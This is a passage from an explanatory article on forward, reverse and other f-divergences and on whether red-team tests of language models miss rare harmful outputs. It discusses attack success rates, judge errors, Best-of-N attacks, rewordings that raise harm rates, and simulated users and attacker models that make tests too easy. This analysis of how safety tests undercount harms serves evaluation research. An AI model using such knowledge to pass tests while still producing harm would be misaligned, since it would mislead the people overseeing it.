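# Mode-seeking and mass-covering divergences, and whether red-team sampling misses rare harmful outputs

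## What a generative model's rare outputs are, and how red-team tests look for them

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other data by drawing at random from a probability distribution. Training adjusts the model's parameters until this distribution, called the learned distribution, is close to a target, such as the distribution of human-written text. Many of the usual measures of closeness belong to a family called f-divergences. Some are mass-covering, which means they penalise the model heavily wherever it gives too little probability to something the target can produce. Others are mode-seeking, which means they penalise it heavily for producing things the target rarely produces, and only lightly for leaving out parts of the target.

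Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its failures before anyone else does. For a language model, this mostly means sending it prompts that might draw a harmful answer and checking the outputs. A model trained with a mode-seeking divergence may give very little probability to unusual outputs, some of them harmful, so a test that samples only a few outputs may miss the harmful ones. Whether this concern is sound depends largely on what that low probability is compared with.

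### How a language model gives every response a probability

Language models work with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The vocabulary is fixed and usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Given a prompt, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. A random draw with those probabilities picks a token. The program appends it to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again with the longer text as its input. This goes on until the draw lands on a special token that marks the end. The procedure has the name ancestral sampling, which *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) also uses. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

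$$q(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the response (the last is the end marker), and $q$ is the learned distribution.

A language model gives some probability to every possible response, including harmful ones, because the softmax never returns exactly zero. Some decoding settings, the rules by which a program picks tokens from the probabilities, do make certain responses impossible by cutting off the least likely tokens at each step. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) calculates that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 different continuations just 20 tokens long. With so many possible responses, nearly any particular one of ordinary length is improbable. If a model writes 200 tokens and each had a probability of 0.9, that exact text had less than one chance in a billion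 of appearing.

The probability of one exact text is therefore a poor measure of risk. A model might refuse a request 99.99% of the time, with that probability spread over countless wordings that are each improbable. The remaining 0.01% might be spread over countless ways of complying, and a tester cares about that total. "Tail" can mean either the outputs that each have low probability or a set of outputs whose total probability is low. The second meaning is nearly always the useful one for harm. Testers sample because nobody can list every output in such a set and add up the probabilities.

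### The basic test

In the simplest red-team test, the tester chooses a set of prompts, samples one or a few responses to each, has a judge mark the harmful ones, and reports their share, usually called the attack success rate. The judge can be a person, but in large tests it is a classifier or another language model.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case. The study tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without using any trick to get round the models' refusals. One request asks for help with an email that deceives people into revealing their banking details. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1, and 0.75 or more counted as harmful. When the models gave one response per prompt and always chose the most likely token (greedy decoding),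 Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to five of the 313 prompts (1.6%).

Developers of the largest models run more elaborate versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that use one set of prompts built from real conversations in which existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Another set was produced against earlier GPT models by attacker models, which are language models that write prompts meant to draw out harmful responses. In a further test, the attacker converses with the model over several turns and may try again, and the model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all *n*. OpenAI runs these tests without the classifiers and other safeguards used in the product. The difficult prompts were chosen because they are hard, and OpenAI warns that the error rates on them are not representative of average production traffic.

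### The harm rate of a prompt

A prompt's harm rate is the probability that one sampled response to it is judged harmful. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability, and Angell and colleagues call it query risk. A single response is either harmful or not, so it is a poor guide to a rate that can take any value from zero to one. According to *The Instability of Safety* (2025), tests with one response per prompt put 7.6% of prompts in the wrong class.

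The average harm rate over a set of prompts is the expected share of responses that are harmful. It differs from the share of prompts that draw at least one harmful response, which can rise but not fall as the tester samples more. Suppose one model always complies with 20 out of 100 prompts and never with the other 80, while a second model complies with each of the 100 prompts 20% of the time. Both have an average harm rate of 20%. After 50 responses to each prompt, the first model has still given a harmful response to exactly 20 prompts, while the second has almost certainly done so for all 100.

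The two numbers also differ in this way for real models. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sampled 49 responses per prompt from two old Llama 2 chat models under each of 49 decoding settings. The average share of harmful responses stayed near 0.2 under all but the most random settings. The share of prompts with at least one harmful response rose as the settings grew more random, because the harm rate for many prompts rose slightly from practically zero.

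Published results often mix up the two. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a comparison in which one attack method scored 0.89 and an established rival 0.31 on the same model. For the first score, a prompt counted as broken if the most harmful-looking of 392 responses was harmful, while the second used a single response per prompt. A prompt with a harm rate of just 1% would yield at least one harmful response in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the comparison provides very little evidence about which attack is better. On the benchmark of Angell and colleagues, the share of prompts on which Llama-3.1-8B failed at least once rose from 1.6% with a single greedy response to 74% with 10,000 randomly sampled ones. Most of those prompts had a harm rate too low to detect from one response.

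The judge decides which responses count as harmful, so its mistakes change the measured harm rate. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two systems each fail half the time, and a judge is right on 80% of the responses from each. Because the judge errs in different directions on the two, it reports failure rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that Best-of-N, a popular attack that tries many variations of a prompt, owes a disproportionate part of its reported success to harmless responses that judges mark as harmful.

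The problem is worse for rare harms than these examples suggest. Suppose the true harm rate is 1 in 10,000 and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. Out of 100,000 responses, about 10 are harmful, and the judge flags about 1,000 others. Without a second check on the flagged responses, almost all of the measured rate comes from false positives. A judge that misses an unusual kind of harm makes the measured rate too low instead, and taking more samples does not correct this.

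### Under-sampled relative to what?

A model under-produces rare outputs only relative to some reference, and there are at least two possible references besides the model's own distribution.

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, criticizes many accounts of the target distribution in training for using one letter for three different things: the unknown distribution of all text in a language, the finite corpus that developers collected from it, and the model fitted to that corpus. The corpus alone would make a useless model, since it gives zero probability to every sentence it does not contain. The fitted model spreads probability over unseen text, but it will generally not match the true distribution exactly, however much data there is, because the family of functions it comes from need not contain that distribution. It therefore gives some outputs less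 probability than the true distribution does and others more. A chat model is then trained with rewards, and the target of this later training is a reweighted version of the earlier model, with more probability on responses that score well. Developers reward harmless answers, so a shortfall of harmful text relative to the original corpus is largely what they intended.

The other candidate is what users meet in deployment, which depends on their prompts and the product's settings. Jones and colleagues give two reasons why a model can pass a test and still produce harmful outputs in deployment. Deployment prompts may differ in kind from test prompts, or they may come from the same distribution but be orders of magnitude more numerous. At a harm rate of one in a million, a million queries a day produce on average one harmful output daily. Test prompts usually do differ in kind. Williams, Sheahan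 and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the usual ones as a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs, chosen because they are likely to cause failures. This helps testers find failures but makes the tests a bad way to estimate how often failures occur. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text) contains safety guidance, than through the programming interface with no system prompt. The distribution over responses differed even though the model's parameters were the same.

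Suppose that, for some prompt, the training target gives a kind of harmful response a probability of 1 in 1,000, but the trained model gives it 1 in 100,000. A tester who samples the model will measure a rate of 1 in 100,000, averaged over many repetitions of the test. Users who send the same prompt under the same settings will meet the harm at that rate too, because they draw from the same distribution. The deployed model is therefore safer than its target in this respect, and sampling measures that correctly. The tester needs far more samples to see an example at the lower rate, but the same would be true if the target's probability were also 1 in 100,000 and the model matched it perfectly.

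However, the low rate applies only to that exact prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without any adversarial intent. For one request, the estimated harm rate of Microsoft's Phi-4 model was 5 × 10^-12 with the original wording and about 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst of 25 rewordings. Even an accurate measurement of the original wording would have misled a tester about the request as a whole.

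### When the model stands in for something else

The argument changes when the sampled model is a substitute for what the tester cares about. Simulated users are the clearest case. Developers increasingly use a second language model to play the user when they test an assistant over a long conversation, but the tester wants to know how the assistant treats real people. If the simulator rarely or never behaves like some of them, the test rarely or never reaches the harms those people would set off. More samples describe the simulator more exactly, but they don't make it more like real users.

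Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 user simulators with real users in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They took 5,000 real coding conversations and 5,000 real writing conversations, had each simulator pursue the same goals, sorted descriptions of the users' behaviour into 500 clusters, and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each. They measured the difference with forward KL, a mass-covering divergence that grows when the simulator misses behaviours that real users show. On coding, the best simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a forward KL of 0.26, against 0.025 between two matched groups of real users. It missed terse, transactional and commanding users, and added greetings and thanks that real users mostly leave out. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports a similar difference,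 with 29% of human turns being short, against 1% of turns by GPT-4o in the user's role. It concludes that such simulators give the tested system an "easy mode".

These gaps should not be attributed to a mode-seeking divergence. Nearly all the simulators of Mehri and colleagues were general-purpose models instructed to act as a user, and only two were trained for the role. For most of them, the reverse KL, which grows when a simulator shows behaviours that real users do not, was also about as large as the forward KL, so they invented roughly as much as they left out. The results do establish that a stand-in can lack behaviours that matter, and that sampling the stand-in will not reveal what is missing. Comparing it with real users will, and real data can also help fill the gaps. In *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026), simulators given attributes drawn from real conversations came much closer to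 real users, while simulators given off-the-shelf personas collapsed into similar patterns.

Attacker models are also stand-ins for all the people who might try to misuse a system. If an attacker model produces only a few reliable kinds of prompt, the other kinds go untried and the model under test looks safer than it is, however faithfully the tester samples its responses.

The worry about mode-seeking training and missed harms raises three separate questions: whether a trained model gives rare outputs less probability than its training target does, whether a test draws enough samples to see what the model produces, and whether the test's prompts cover those the model will receive in deployment. The choice of divergence directly affects the first. It can affect the second by making a harm rarer, though the harm is then rarer for users too. It can distort the test's coverage of deployment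 prompts when a trained model writes the test prompts.

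## How forward KL, reverse KL and other f-divergences penalise missing rare outputs

Whether a trained model gives rare outputs too little probability depends partly on how heavily its training divergence penalises the shortfall. An f-divergence compares two distributions through the ratio of the probabilities they give to each outcome. Let $p$ be the target distribution, $q$ the learned distribution and $u = p(x)/q(x)$ the ratio at outcome $x$. A ratio of 100 means that the model gives the outcome a hundredth of the probability the target gives it. Each convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$ defines one divergence:

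$$D_f(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x q(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)$$

The average of $u$ under $q$ is 1, and the average of a convex function is never below its value at the average, so the divergence is never negative. It is zero when the two distributions match. According to Sason's *On f-Divergences* (2018), several statisticians introduced the family independently in the early 1960s.

Particular choices of $f$ give the familiar divergences. With $f(u) = u \log u$, each term becomes $q \cdot (p/q) \cdot \log(p/q)$, and the sum is forward KL, $\sum p \log(p/q)$. With $f(u) = -\log u$, the sum is reverse KL, $\sum q \log(q/p)$. With $f(u) = (u-1)^2$, the sum is the chi-squared divergence, $\sum (p-q)^2/q$, which is also the variance of the ratio $u$ under $q$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average $m = (p+q)/2$ and equals $\tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(p\|m)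 + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(q\|m)$. The Jeffreys divergence is the sum of forward and reverse KL.

Adding a multiple of $u - 1$ to $f$ leaves the divergence unchanged, because the extra terms sum to zero. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues, 2020) uses this freedom to give $f$ a slope of zero at $u = 1$. Then $f$ is never negative, so each outcome contributes a non-negative amount to the divergence. In this form, an outcome contributes $p\log(p/q) - p + q$ to forward KL and $q\log(q/p) + p - q$ to reverse KL. The table gives the contribution of a region to which one distribution gives a small probability $\varepsilon$ and the other gives none.

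| Divergence | $f(u)$ with slope zero at $u=1$ | Target gives $\varepsilon$, model gives 0 | Target gives 0, model gives $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | $u\log u - u + 1$ | infinite | $\varepsilon$ |
| Reverse KL | $-\log u + u - 1$ | $\varepsilon$ | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\tfrac12\left[u\log u - (u+1)\log\tfrac{u+1}{2}\right]$ | $0.35\,\varepsilon$ | $0.35\,\varepsilon$ |
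| Chi-squared ($q$ in the denominator) | $(u-1)^2$ | infinite | $\varepsilon$ |
| Jeffreys | $(u-1)\log u$ | infinite | infinite |

A one-parameter family joins the two KLs. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, uses a version that, for distributions that sum to one, reduces to

$$D_\alpha(p\,\|\,q) = \frac{1 - \sum_x p(x)^{\alpha}\, q(x)^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

This approaches reverse KL as $\alpha$ goes to 0 and forward KL as $\alpha$ goes to 1, and at $\alpha = 2$ it is half the chi-squared divergence. For $\alpha$ below 1, the penalty for setting $q(x)$ to zero is $p(x)/(1-\alpha)$. The penalty for missing an outcome is therefore $p(x)$ under reverse KL and ten times that at $\alpha = 0.9$, and it becomes infinite only when $\alpha$ reaches 1. Readers of the language-model literature should check which way a paper numbers the family. Kruszewski, Erbacher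 and colleagues (2025) use it to train theorem-proving models in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, and they assign 0 to forward KL and 1 to reverse KL.

### One Gaussian fitted to two peaks

The labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" come from a standard example. Minka takes a target with two peaks, one tall and narrow, the other short and wide, and fits a single Gaussian (bell curve) by minimising $D_\alpha$, though one Gaussian cannot match both peaks. When $\alpha$ is a large negative number, the best fit covers only the peak that holds more probability, even if the other peak is taller. As $\alpha$ rises, the fit widens, changing most around $\alpha = 0.5$, until it covers both peaks and the valley between them.

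*Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* (Zhong, Mo and colleagues, 2019) gives a numerical example. The target has a central peak with 90% of the probability and two side peaks with 5% each, ten standard deviations away on either side. A Gaussian fitted to the central peak has a reverse KL of at most 0.16, yet it assigns a probability of about one in a billion to the intervals containing the side peaks, compared with 10% under the target.

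Minimising forward KL gives a very different Gaussian. As Minka notes, it has the same mean and variance as the target, so its standard deviation here is about 3.3. It gives the side peaks' intervals about 7% of its probability, fairly close to the correct 10%. But it also puts about a third between 3 and 7 units from the centre, where the target has roughly 0.3%. A generator with this fault would produce a lot of output unlike anything in its training data.

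If the side peaks stay in the same places but together hold only 1 in 10,000 of the probability, the target's variance is 1.01, so the Gaussian that minimises forward KL is almost identical to the central peak alone. It gives the side peaks' intervals a probability of about 2.4 in a billion, which is roughly 40,000 times too low. A wider Gaussian would cover them better but fit the other 99.99% of the target worse, and the worse fit would outweigh the better coverage in the average. So forward KL is mass-covering for peaks that hold a sizeable share of the probability, but a model too simple to represent a very rare peak separately can nearly ignore it under either KL.

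Minimising reverse KL can also produce a fit that covers more than one peak. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, fitted a Gaussian $q$ to a mixture $p$ of two Gaussians this way, and $q$ spread over both peaks and the valley between them. Reverse KL equals the cross-entropy of $q$ with $p$ minus the entropy of $q$ (a measure of how spread out $q$ is). The cross-entropy term penalises probability in the valley, while the entropy term lowers the divergence when $q$ is wider. If the valley is shallow enough, a wide $q$ has a lower divergence than one concentrated on a single peak.

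### Tail weights

The labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" don't fully describe how divergences treat large errors. The Jensen-Shannon and Jeffreys divergences are both symmetric, so neither is mode-seeking or mass-covering, but Jensen-Shannon has a maximum value while Jeffreys can grow without limit. Shannon and colleagues replace the labels with a pair of numbers.

They call an outcome a left mismatch if the model gives it more probability than the target does, because then $u$ is below 1, on the left of the graph of $f$. An outcome is a right mismatch if the model gives it less probability than the target does. A harmful response that the model under-produces is therefore a right mismatch. The tail weights $(L, R)$ describe the second derivative of $f$ far from $u = 1$:

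$$f''(u) \sim C\,u^{-L} \ \text{ as } u \to 0, \qquad f''(u) \sim D\,u^{R-3} \ \text{ as } u \to \infty$$

with $C$ and $D$ positive constants. For forward KL, $f''(u) = 1/u$, which gives $L = 1$ and $R = 2$. For reverse KL, $f''(u) = 1/u^2$, and the two weights change places.

| Divergence | Left weight | Right weight | Bounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1 | 2 | no |
| Reverse KL | 2 | 1 | no |
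| Jensen-Shannon | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Jeffreys | 2 | 2 | no |
| Softened reverse KL | 2 | 0 | no |
| Chi-squared ($q$ in the denominator) | 0 | 3 | no |

The last row is the chi-squared divergence from Shannon and colleagues' table with the two distributions swapped. Their version has $p$ in the denominator and weights (3, 0). A divergence is bounded if and only if both of its weights are below 2.

The right weight determines how the penalty grows as the model's probability for an outcome shrinks and the target's stays fixed. With a right weight of 3, the penalty eventually grows in proportion to the ratio $u$, so a further tenfold drop in the model's probability makes the penalty about ten times as large. With a right weight of 2, the penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio, so each further tenfold drop adds the same amount. With a right weight of 1 or 0, the penalty levels off, and further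 drops then add almost nothing to it.

Shannon and colleagues found that the most common way of training generative adversarial networks (GANs) approximately minimises a divergence called softened reverse KL. A GAN has a generator, which makes images or other data, and a critic, which learns to tell them from real ones. The original training scheme approximately minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is nearly at its maximum when the two distributions barely overlap, so the generator gets a very weak signal early in training. Practitioners therefore use a different update for the generator, the non-saturating loss, which many of them regarded as a harmless change that led to the same end point.

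Shannon and colleagues show that the non-saturating trick changes the divergence. If the critic's training uses a function $h$, the non-saturating update follows the divergence whose second derivative is $h''(u)/u$. Jensen-Shannon, scaled so that its second derivative at 1 is 1, has $h''(u) = 2/(u(u+1))$. Dividing by $u$ gives $2/(u^2(u+1))$, the second derivative for a softened reverse KL, $4\,\mathrm{KL}(\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12 q \,\|\, p)$. The division raises the left weight from 1 to 2 and lowers the right weight from 1 to 0, so non-saturating training penalises unrealistic images more than the original scheme does and penalises missing images less. In a small test, they trained a one-Gaussian generator on a mixture of two Gaussians. The original update settled at the minimum of Jensen-Shannon and the non-saturating one at the minimum of softened reverse KL. They suggest that this change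 of divergence explains why GANs often produce sharp but unvaried images.

A heavy right tail can make training updates vary widely when training relies on samples from the model itself. Xu, Nie and Vahdat (2025), in *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching*, train a fast image generator to imitate a slower one. They derive a weight of $u^2 f''(u)$ for each generated sample's effect on the update, where $u$ is the target's probability divided by the model's. At a ratio of 100, the weight is 1 for reverse KL, 100 for forward KL, about 0.99 for Jensen-Shannon and about 0.01 for softened reverse KL. However, the weight applies only to samples the generator produces. If the model gives a region a probability of one in a million, forward KL relies on a very large correction that occurs about once in a million samples. Xu and colleagues accordingly list forward KL's variance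 as high. Ordinary next-token training avoids this problem because its examples come from the data, where they appear at the target's rate.

### A harm with a target probability of 1 in 10,000

Suppose that, for some prompt, the target gives a set of harmful responses a total probability of 1 in 10,000, and the model gives it 1 in 1,000,000. Suppose also that the two distributions agree on everything else, meaning the relative probabilities of responses within the harmful set and of responses outside it. The sums then have only two terms. With natural logarithms, which give the answer in units called nats, forward KL is

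$$10^{-4}\ln 100 + 0.9999\,\ln\frac{0.9999}{0.999999} \approx 0.00046 - 0.00010 = 0.00036$$

and reverse KL is

$$10^{-6}\ln\frac{1}{100} + 0.999999\,\ln\frac{0.999999}{0.9999} \approx -0.000005 + 0.000099 \approx 0.00009$$

The chi-squared divergence is about $(0.000099)^2 / 0.000001 \approx 0.0098$. The next table adds two variations. In one, the model gives the harmful set zero probability. In the other, the two probabilities are swapped, so the model overproduces harmful outputs by a factor of 100.

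| Divergence | Model gives 1 in 1,000,000 | Model gives 0 | Target 1 in 1,000,000, model 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.00036 | infinite | 0.00009 |
| Reverse KL | 0.00009 | 0.00010 | 0.00036 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.000032 | 0.000035 | 0.000032 |
| Softened reverse KL (without the factor of 4) | 0.000015 | 0.000015 | 0.00015 |
| Chi-squared ($q$ in the denominator) | 0.0098 | infinite | 0.0001 |

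Comparisons along a row mean more than comparisons down a column, because multiplying a divergence by a constant does not change which model minimises it. Forward KL penalises the hundredfold shortfall nearly four times as much as the hundredfold excess, and reverse KL does the opposite. Chi-squared penalises the shortfall 100 times as much as the excess, while softened reverse KL penalises the excess about 10 times as much as the shortfall. Reverse KL is only 0.000006 nats higher for complete absence than for a hundredfold shortfall.

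Forward KL rules out an exact zero, but 0.00036 nats is a tiny penalty. It is the same penalty a model would get for giving a probability of 51.3% to something with a true probability of 50%. If the model's next-token predictions are off by an average of 0.01 nats per token, the forward KL for whole responses of 200 tokens is 2 nats, over 5,000 times as much as the shortfall in the harmful set contributes. Training that reduces the total will mostly correct those common errors.

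The penalty also rises slowly as the shortfall gets worse. Each further tenfold reduction in the model's probability for the harmful set adds about 0.00023 nats, so that probability would have to fall to about $10^{-48}$ before the set alone contributed 0.01 nats. No feasible amount of sampling could distinguish a probability that small from zero.

These figures are minimums for the given mismatch. All f-divergences satisfy the data processing inequality, which implies that merging outcomes into groups can lower the divergence but never raise it. If the model also got the proportions wrong within the harmful set, the full divergence would be larger. A low forward KL therefore does limit how much of the target can be badly under-produced, and Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give the limit. They define the coverage profile $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ as the probability,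 under the target, of drawing a response whose ratio $p/q$ is at least $N$. Forward KL is the mean of $\log(p/q)$ under the target, while the coverage profile describes its upper tail. For any $N$ of at least $e$ (about 2.72),

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\ln(N/e)}$$

In the example with $N = 100$, the right side is $0.0003615 / 3.605 \approx 0.0001003$, very close to the true value of 0.0001. A forward KL of 0.00036 therefore guarantees that at most about 1 in 10,000 of the target's probability has a hundredfold shortfall. At 2 nats, the guaranteed limit rises to 55%, which is useless for rare harms.

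The bound can also be very loose, because a large forward KL may come from many small errors spread over long responses, with few outputs badly under-produced. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the final forward KL grew in proportion to sequence length, but the coverage profile did not grow. They were interested in rare correct answers, which later training could make common, but the definition of the coverage profile applies equally to rare harmful ones.

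The infinite penalty for zeros matters less in practice than the formula suggests. The softmax keeps a language model's penalty finite unless decoding settings remove tokens. Training also uses only a finite sample of the target. Chen and colleagues consider the simplest case, a model that learns the probability of one rare event by counting how often it occurs in the data. If the event has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and there are 10,000 examples, there is a 37% chance that it never appears. The best fit to those examples then gives the event a probability of zero, so the forward KL from the true distribution is infinite, but this can't be detected from the training loss. With several times as many examples, the estimate is very likely to be at least half the true value. Forward KL protects rare outputs only if they appear in the training data or the model can infer them from related examples.

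### When the choice of divergence matters little

The Gaussian picture depends on the model being unable to match the target. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reproduces it with a single Gaussian, then repeats the exercise with a categorical distribution, which has a separately adjustable probability for each outcome. The categorical distribution closely approximates a target with several peaks under either KL. Both divergences are zero only when $q = p$, so if the model can represent the target and training finds the best solution, the choice between them does not affect the result.

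Language models are much more flexible than a Gaussian, but they can still fail to match their target distribution. In distillation, a smaller "student" model is trained to imitate a larger "teacher". According to *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026), the assumptions of sufficient capacity and exact optimisation rarely hold in this setting, because vocabularies are large and the student is often much smaller than the teacher.

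The divergences also agree when the two distributions are already close. Near $u = 1$, with the slope of $f$ set to zero, any smooth $f$ is approximately $\tfrac12 f''(1)(u-1)^2$, so

$$D_f(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac12 f''(1) \sum_x \frac{(p(x)-q(x))^2}{q(x)}$$

When two distributions are close, every smooth f-divergence with $f''(1) > 0$ is approximately a constant multiple of the chi-squared divergence. Shannon (2020), in *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training*, and Sason both note this. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, show that the gradients also agree. A student that starts close to its teacher and can match it will therefore train almost identically under forward and reverse KL.

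However, this result applies only to distributions that are close in a strict sense. *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015) requires even the largest ratio between the two distributions to approach 1, so a small total divergence is not enough. In the 1-in-10,000 example, the distributions differ by less than 0.0001 in the probability of any set of outputs, yet the ratio on the harmful set is 100. Half the chi-squared divergence is 0.0049, forward KL is 0.00036 and reverse KL is 0.00009, so the approximation fails badly. The choice of divergence can therefore affect how strongly training corrects a rare output even when the distributions are almost identical on common ones. Under either KL the correction is weak, because both values are so small.

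Zucchet and Linderman study a model that is more flexible than a single Gaussian but still can't match its target perfectly. Their small softmax model, the student, has a vocabulary of 64 tokens and, by default, 2,048 contexts, too many for it to fit them all exactly. They prove that, once training with forward KL has converged, the student's average entropy equals the teacher's plus the remaining forward KL. Next-token training is forward KL training with the data as the teacher, so a language model that doesn't fully match its data should end up too uncertain on average. Reverse KL usually left the student with lower entropy than its teacher, but with higher entropy when there were too many contexts to fit or the teacher's predictions were very spread out. In their experiments with real language models, reverse KL never raised average entropy above the teacher's.

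This supports the textbook contrast for typical predictions, since forward KL spreads probability out and reverse KL concentrates it in most of the conditions tested. But average entropy is a poor guide to the probability of any particular rare output. A model can spread extra probability over many harmless wordings and still give a particular harmful response a hundredth of the probability that the target does.

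## Whether likelihood-trained and adversarially trained generators under-represent rare outputs

Ordinary language-model training minimises forward KL, although developers usually describe it as predicting the next token. The loss is the average of $-\log q$ over the tokens of the training text, each taken given the tokens before it. Adding up the losses for one sequence gives $-\log q(x)$ for the whole sequence. Let $\hat p$ be the distribution that picks one of the $N$ training sequences at random. Aboulalaâ expands the forward KL from $\hat p$ as

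$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,q) = -H(\hat p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log q(x_i)$$

The first term is the negative entropy of the training data, which does not depend on the model. The second is the training loss. Minimising this loss is the same as maximising the likelihood of the training data, so it also minimises the forward KL from that data to the model. This divergence is a sum of the forward KLs for each context, weighted by how often the context occurs. A context that occurs once in a billion tokens has almost no weight in the total.

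Maximum likelihood training limits how much a model can under-represent the tail, and Chen and colleagues prove a bound under certain assumptions. If the model gives a training example a hundredth of the probability that the target does, its log-likelihood on that example is $\log 100$ lower than the target's. With many such examples, the model would fit the data worse than the target does, so it could not be the best-fitting model in any family that contains the target. The share of the target's probability on outputs that the model underweights a hundredfold therefore shrinks as the training set grows.

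However, the guarantee has a lower limit. For a family with roughly $d$ adjustable parameters and $n$ training examples, Chen and colleagues construct a case in which a share of order $d/n$ stays badly under-produced. Language models have billions of parameters, and this way of counting complexity is probably much too pessimistic for them, so we cannot use the theorem to tell whether a real model preserves a harm with a target probability of 1 in 10,000. A falling loss would not show this either, because in their graph-reasoning experiment, coverage sometimes got worse during training while forward KL kept improving.

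### An artificial language with known probabilities

Measuring the shortfall on a particular sentence requires its true probability, which nobody knows for English. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) therefore used a language model as the target. They trained a GPT-2-medium model, small by current standards, on 1.5 million sentences from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They treated its output as an artificial language in which they could compute any sentence's probability exactly. For most experiments they sampled the model at a temperature of 0.85, which shifts some probability towards likelier tokens, and they accounted for this when computing the true probabilities.

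Next they drew 1 million sentences from the artificial language and trained new models on them: two sizes of GPT-2 and an LSTM, which is an older type of neural network. They drew another 500,000 sentences for testing and computed for each

$$\mathrm{error}(x) = \log q(x) - \log p(x)$$

where $p$ is the artificial language and $q$ the new model. A negative error means that the new model gives the sentence too little probability. Most of the test sentences had negative errors.

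This result is less informative than it looks, because the test sentences came from the target. The average error over such samples is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log q(x) - \log p(x)\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

which cannot be positive. Any model that differs from its target underestimates the target's samples on average in this sense, whether its mistakes concern rare sentences or common ones.

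The definition does not determine how the error varies with rarity. LeBrun and colleagues sorted the test sentences by true probability and found that the error grew non-linearly as the sentences got rarer. Rare sentences also tend to be longer, which gives a model more tokens to get wrong. To test whether length explained the pattern, the researchers multiplied the average error per token by sentence length. The actual errors on long sentences were worse than this predicted, so ordinary token errors adding up do not fully explain the pattern.

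The errors came from generalisation. After about five passes through the training set, GPT-2-medium gave both rare and common training sentences almost exactly their true probabilities. It still made errors on new sentences, and the gap in error between rare and common ones stayed about the same.

LeBrun and colleagues trained GPT-2-medium, GPT-2-large and an LSTM on 60 fresh batches of 500,000 sentences, 30 million in total. The models' errors shrank at first and then levelled off, and the models still underestimated rare sentences the most. Lack of capacity is unlikely to be the reason, since GPT-2-medium has the same architecture as the model that defined the language. Imperfect optimisation or too little data seems more plausible. The pattern also held at a temperature of 1, and for learners that started from OpenAI's pretrained GPT-2 models. It was worse when the target language was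 less spread out.

The missing probability went to malformed strings, not to common sentences. LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, and scored the resulting 15 million strings under both distributions. As the edits accumulated, the new model went from underestimating the strings to overestimating them. Among strings with equally low true probability, it underestimated genuine samples of the language and overestimated heavily scrambled ones. It also overestimated strings of random tokens. They conclude that these models spread probability too evenly over possible sequences. A mode-seeking model would be expected to do the opposite and concentrate probability on common sentences.

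For harm, though, what matters is the total probability of a set of responses, and an average log error can be misleading about totals. For any set $S$ of sentences, the average error over target samples that fall in $S$ is

$$\log\frac{q(S)}{p(S)} - \mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,q_S)$$

where $p_S$ and $q_S$ are the two distributions restricted to $S$. The second term lowers the average even if the model gives $S$ exactly the right total. Suppose $S$ contains two equally likely sentences, and the model gives one of them 1.9 times its true probability and the other 0.1 times. The total is correct, but the average error is −0.83, which looks like a shortfall of more than half. Some of the growing error on rare sentences may therefore come from misjudging which rare sentences are likelier than others. The overestimated scrambled strings do suggest that well-formed sentences lost some probability overall,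 but the experiment does not say how much.

### Larger models and other measures of the tail

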